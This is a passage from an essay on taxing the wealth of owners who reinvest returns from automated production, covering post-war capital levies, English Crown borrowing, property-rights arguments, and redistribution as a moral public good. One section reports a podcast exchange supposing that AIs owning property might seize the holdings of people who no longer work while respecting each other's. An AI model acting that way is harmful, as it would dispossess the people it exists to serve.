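Leaving wealth untaxed can frighten savers too. The more unequal a country becomes, the more its majority would gain from seizing wealth, so owners may not trust low taxes to last. Hemel calls the resulting loss of work and saving the "shadow tax of inequality", and argues that a moderate tax now can make a later seizure less likely. In some countries, owners feel safe because the tax office is too weak to find their wealth, but such an office couldn't collect a wealth tax either.

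### Levies after the two world wars

Eichengreen (1989) argues in *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice* that a capital levy needn't discourage saving if the government imposes it only in emergencies that everyone can verify and that the government didn't cause. In practice, owners resist, democratic debate takes time, capital leaves, and the emergency subsides before the tax takes effect.

The levies after the First World War mostly fit this account. Those in Germany and Austria set off substantial capital flight. Big landowners and small farmers united against Hungary's levy, and the government soon repealed it. Czechoslovakia acted quickly and controlled the movement of capital, but its levy still raised only about half of what the government expected.

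Eichengreen's main example of a successful levy is the one in occupied Japan in 1946–47, which had a top rate of 90 percent. It fell mainly on the richest 2 or 3 percent of the population and raised more than 10 percent of national income in a year. Officials could buy any asset at its declared value, which made under-declaring risky. Eichengreen attributes the levy's success to the suppression of parts of the democratic process and to its imposition by a foreign power, which meant it did less harm to the reputation of later Japanese governments. When levies were discussed again after the financial crisis, an IMF blog post (2013) cited their history and warned that they had "rarely raised much revenue".

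O'Donovan (2021), in *One-off wealth taxes*, objects that Eichengreen left out the European levies after the Second World War, most of which worked much better. A West German law of 1952 took 50 percent of the net wealth that people held on 21 June 1948, just after a currency reform. Because that date had already passed, nobody could escape the levy by moving wealth. Brassac (2026), in *Taxing Wealth & Enrichment*, puts the total bill at roughly 60 percent of a year's national income. West Germany had an elected parliament by then, so a large levy doesn't require suspending democracy.

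France's 1945 levy took up to 20 percent of wealth and up to 100 percent of wartime gains. The bills came to about 12 percent of national income, but people paid over several years while prices rose by around 50 percent a year. Actual payments were worth little more than 3 percent of national income. Brassac nevertheless considers the levy fairly successful, because the government had never expected it to raise much.

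West Germans had 30 years to pay, so they did not have to sell their firms, but that schedule would make such a levy a weak restraint on an owner who reinvests. Suppose an owner pays a 50 percent levy in 30 equal yearly installments without interest. The fortune ends up about a quarter smaller than it would have been if it earns a 5 percent return, but less than 2 percent smaller if it earns 100 percent.

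O'Donovan thinks taxpayers believed these levies were exceptional because the wars were exceptional. Taxpayers would have less reason to believe this about a levy to pay ordinary debts, such as the 14.25 percent tax on large fortunes that Donald Trump proposed in 1999 to pay off the federal debt. Even a levy prompted by war could be followed by another, as when Italy imposed a second one in 1937 to rearm.

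California's billionaire tax would have had the same difficulty. Health care costs money every year, so a one-time tax could have left the state needing the same money again later. Reinvestors' fortunes also keep growing, so a majority could hardly present a levy on them as an emergency measure.

### The English Crown's creditors

People may not want to lend to a ruler who can take anything. In 1604–05 the English Crown borrowed £111,891, supposedly for one year, and still owed £20,363 in December 1609. The Stuart kings obtained most of their loans by threats and repaid them when they chose.

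North and Weingast (1989) argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 solved this problem. Afterwards, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its agreements, and Parliament represented wealthy people, who had good reason to refuse. Judges also became independent of the Crown. These limits on its power gave the Crown access to far more money than its threats had, and government borrowing rose more than tenfold between 1688 and 1697.

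Critics dispute how much changed in 1688. In a reply also titled *Constitutions and Commitment*, Sussman and Yafeh found that lenders continued to demand a high premium for the risk of lending to the British government, and that this premium rose in the following decades. Stasavage found that the government's credibility depended on which party controlled Parliament, which would mean the constitution protected lenders best when a party friendly to them was in power.

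*Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (Cox 2012) defends a narrower version of the argument, in which the Stuarts' main offense was ignoring Parliament's rights rather than robbing private owners. After 1688, Parliament granted many taxes for only a few months or years at a time, so the king had to keep asking it to renew them. Cox estimates that the threat to let such taxes lapse was worth about 7 percent of the Crown's yearly income under James II and 69 percent under William and Mary. By 1700, tax receipts were three times their average before the revolution.

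Cox's account is more encouraging for a human-centered majority because it shows that a state can tax much more heavily while giving up arbitrary power. Voters could limit their own officials in the same way by letting a wealth tax expire unless a newly elected legislature renews it. But England's taxpayers trusted a Parliament of property owners, while reinvestors would face a legislature elected by people who outnumber them and want to slow them down. Limits on that legislature's power might not win their cooperation.

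### Whether one seizure threatens every owner

Secure property rights might protect ordinary people as well as reinvestors. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, considers a future in which AIs own property and no longer need human labor. He argues that the AIs would leave human property alone, because any AI that helped seize it would have to worry that its own could be seized next. The same worry could restrain human owners who command obedient machines, and voters who want to take those machines.

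Assadi's example is Alaska, where all property is worth roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution and divide that property among themselves, but then every other state would feel less safe, and people everywhere would have less reason to work and invest. Assadi also cites the Bolsheviks' seizure of most land and factories after 1917. Industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent, though a civil war surely caused part of the decline.

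The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objects that Alaskans resemble other Americans, whereas people who produce nothing are easy to single out, so AIs could take those people's property while still respecting each other's. Assadi replies that each generation of AIs will become obsolete too, and will want its savings to be safe when that happens.

That reply works better for human owners than for AIs. After full automation the reinvestors don't work either, so a rule that people who do no useful work lose their property would immediately apply to them too. They would need some other way to distinguish themselves from the people they expropriate, and there are many historical examples of such distinctions.

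Some rulers have robbed one group without abolishing property for everyone else. North and Weingast mention that Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants could lend on a larger scale. Philip IV of France did much the same to the Templars, a rich religious order. Brassac lists modern levies aimed at minorities, including Turkey's in 1942 against non-Muslims and Nazi Germany's in 1938 against Jews. Taiwan and South Korea took land from their landlords, and investors still built factories there. The Bolsheviks took property from nearly every owner, which frightened nearly all of them.

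A seizure therefore alarms other owners only if they can imagine being the next victims. A majority could avoid alarming most owners by taking only from those above a high, fixed threshold. But reinvestors who controlled the machines could also take small shareholders' property without alarming one another, as long as they respected each other's. Property rights do little for people who own nothing, who stand to lose their vote and the payments it secures.

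### Constraining the locusts

Carlsmith gives a reason to accept some of these dangers. The usual hope, which Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, is that people with good values can copy whatever their rivals do to gain power. An owner with good values could then invest as ruthlessly as anyone and eventually spend the proceeds on better things.

It may fail against "locust-like" values, which favor only growth and consuming resources. Suppose two groups are settling the galaxy, and burning all the resources of one star system gets a group to the next slightly sooner. Locusts would burn the first system and get ahead of a group that preserved it to live in. No one can bargain with the locusts to stop the waste, as rivals might agree to end an arms race, because the waste destroys nothing the locusts care about.

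Society would then have to prevent anyone from creating such agents, or limit their growth, reproduction and weapons. Carlsmith finds this frightening because the same control could lead to totalitarian rule or end experimentation and discovery. He also doubts that a world of locusts would be entirely worthless, since they would have to be intelligent and might therefore be conscious. He still concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of constraint.

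A commenter under the talk thinks this exaggerates the danger. If defending territory in space is much easier than attacking it, humane groups can keep what they hold however fast the locusts grow. The commenter puts the chance that defense has this advantage at perhaps 80 percent, so leaving the locusts alone would lose about 20 percent of the future's expected value. Even a perfectly effective system of control would then be worse than leaving them alone if it had more than a one in five chance of ending in a permanent tyranny that destroyed everything of value. The commenter would still want serious precautions wherever attackers might have the advantage.

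Strong defenses help less against reinvestors, who don't need to attack anyone. They can outbid other people for land and energy, pay for election campaigns, and reach unclaimed territory first. The commenter concedes that a race to launch space probes could favor people who don't stop to think.

A wealth tax is much milder than the controls Carlsmith describes. It doesn't forbid anyone to want growth or require anyone to inspect what owners tell their AIs. An ordinary tax office with good records might be enough at a 5 percent return, but at a 100 percent return the tax would have to be so high that the government would need to find every asset and close every border to untaxed capital. The government could then use those powers to take anyone else's property just as easily.

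### Owners who would vote to tax themselves

The majority might need less force if many rich people supported the tax. Christiano explains why they could vote for redistribution even though they wouldn't give the money away on their own.

A hypothetical kingdom has a thousand nobles and a million peasants, and each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants. Each noble cares as much about themselves as about all the peasants together, so they care a million times less about any one peasant. The benefit of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, so a dollar helps a peasant 10,000 times as much as a noble. A noble therefore values giving a peasant a dollar only as much as keeping one cent.

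A tax of one dollar on every noble raises $1,000 for the peasants, which is worth $10 to each noble and costs each of them $1. The nobles therefore vote for the tax but refuse to donate. They keep preferring higher taxes until the two groups have equal total incomes, which requires taxing about 45 percent of the nobles' income if all the money goes to peasants. Christiano calls this kind of redistribution a moral public good, which, like a park or a lighthouse, everyone wants but nobody wants to pay for alone.

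A compulsory tax has a further advantage over voluntary giving when some of the rich reinvest their money rather than donate it. Owners who donate have less to reinvest, so voluntary giving makes them fall behind the reinvestors faster, while a tax takes money from both groups.

Christiano's argument doesn't persuade the reinvestors. A reinvestor who cares only about growth puts no value on what the peasants gain, so a tax on all owners is a pure loss, however many others pay it. One who cared slightly about other people might vote for a tax that kept everyone comfortable, but that tax would be far too low to hold shares steady. Each further dollar would do those people less good, while a dollar added to the reinvestor's fortune would seem as valuable as ever.

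Under this argument, the reinvestors could still be politically isolated if most other rich people voted with the majority. That alliance helps the majority most while these other rich people still own much of the wealth, because they can then fund a campaign as large as the reinvestors'.
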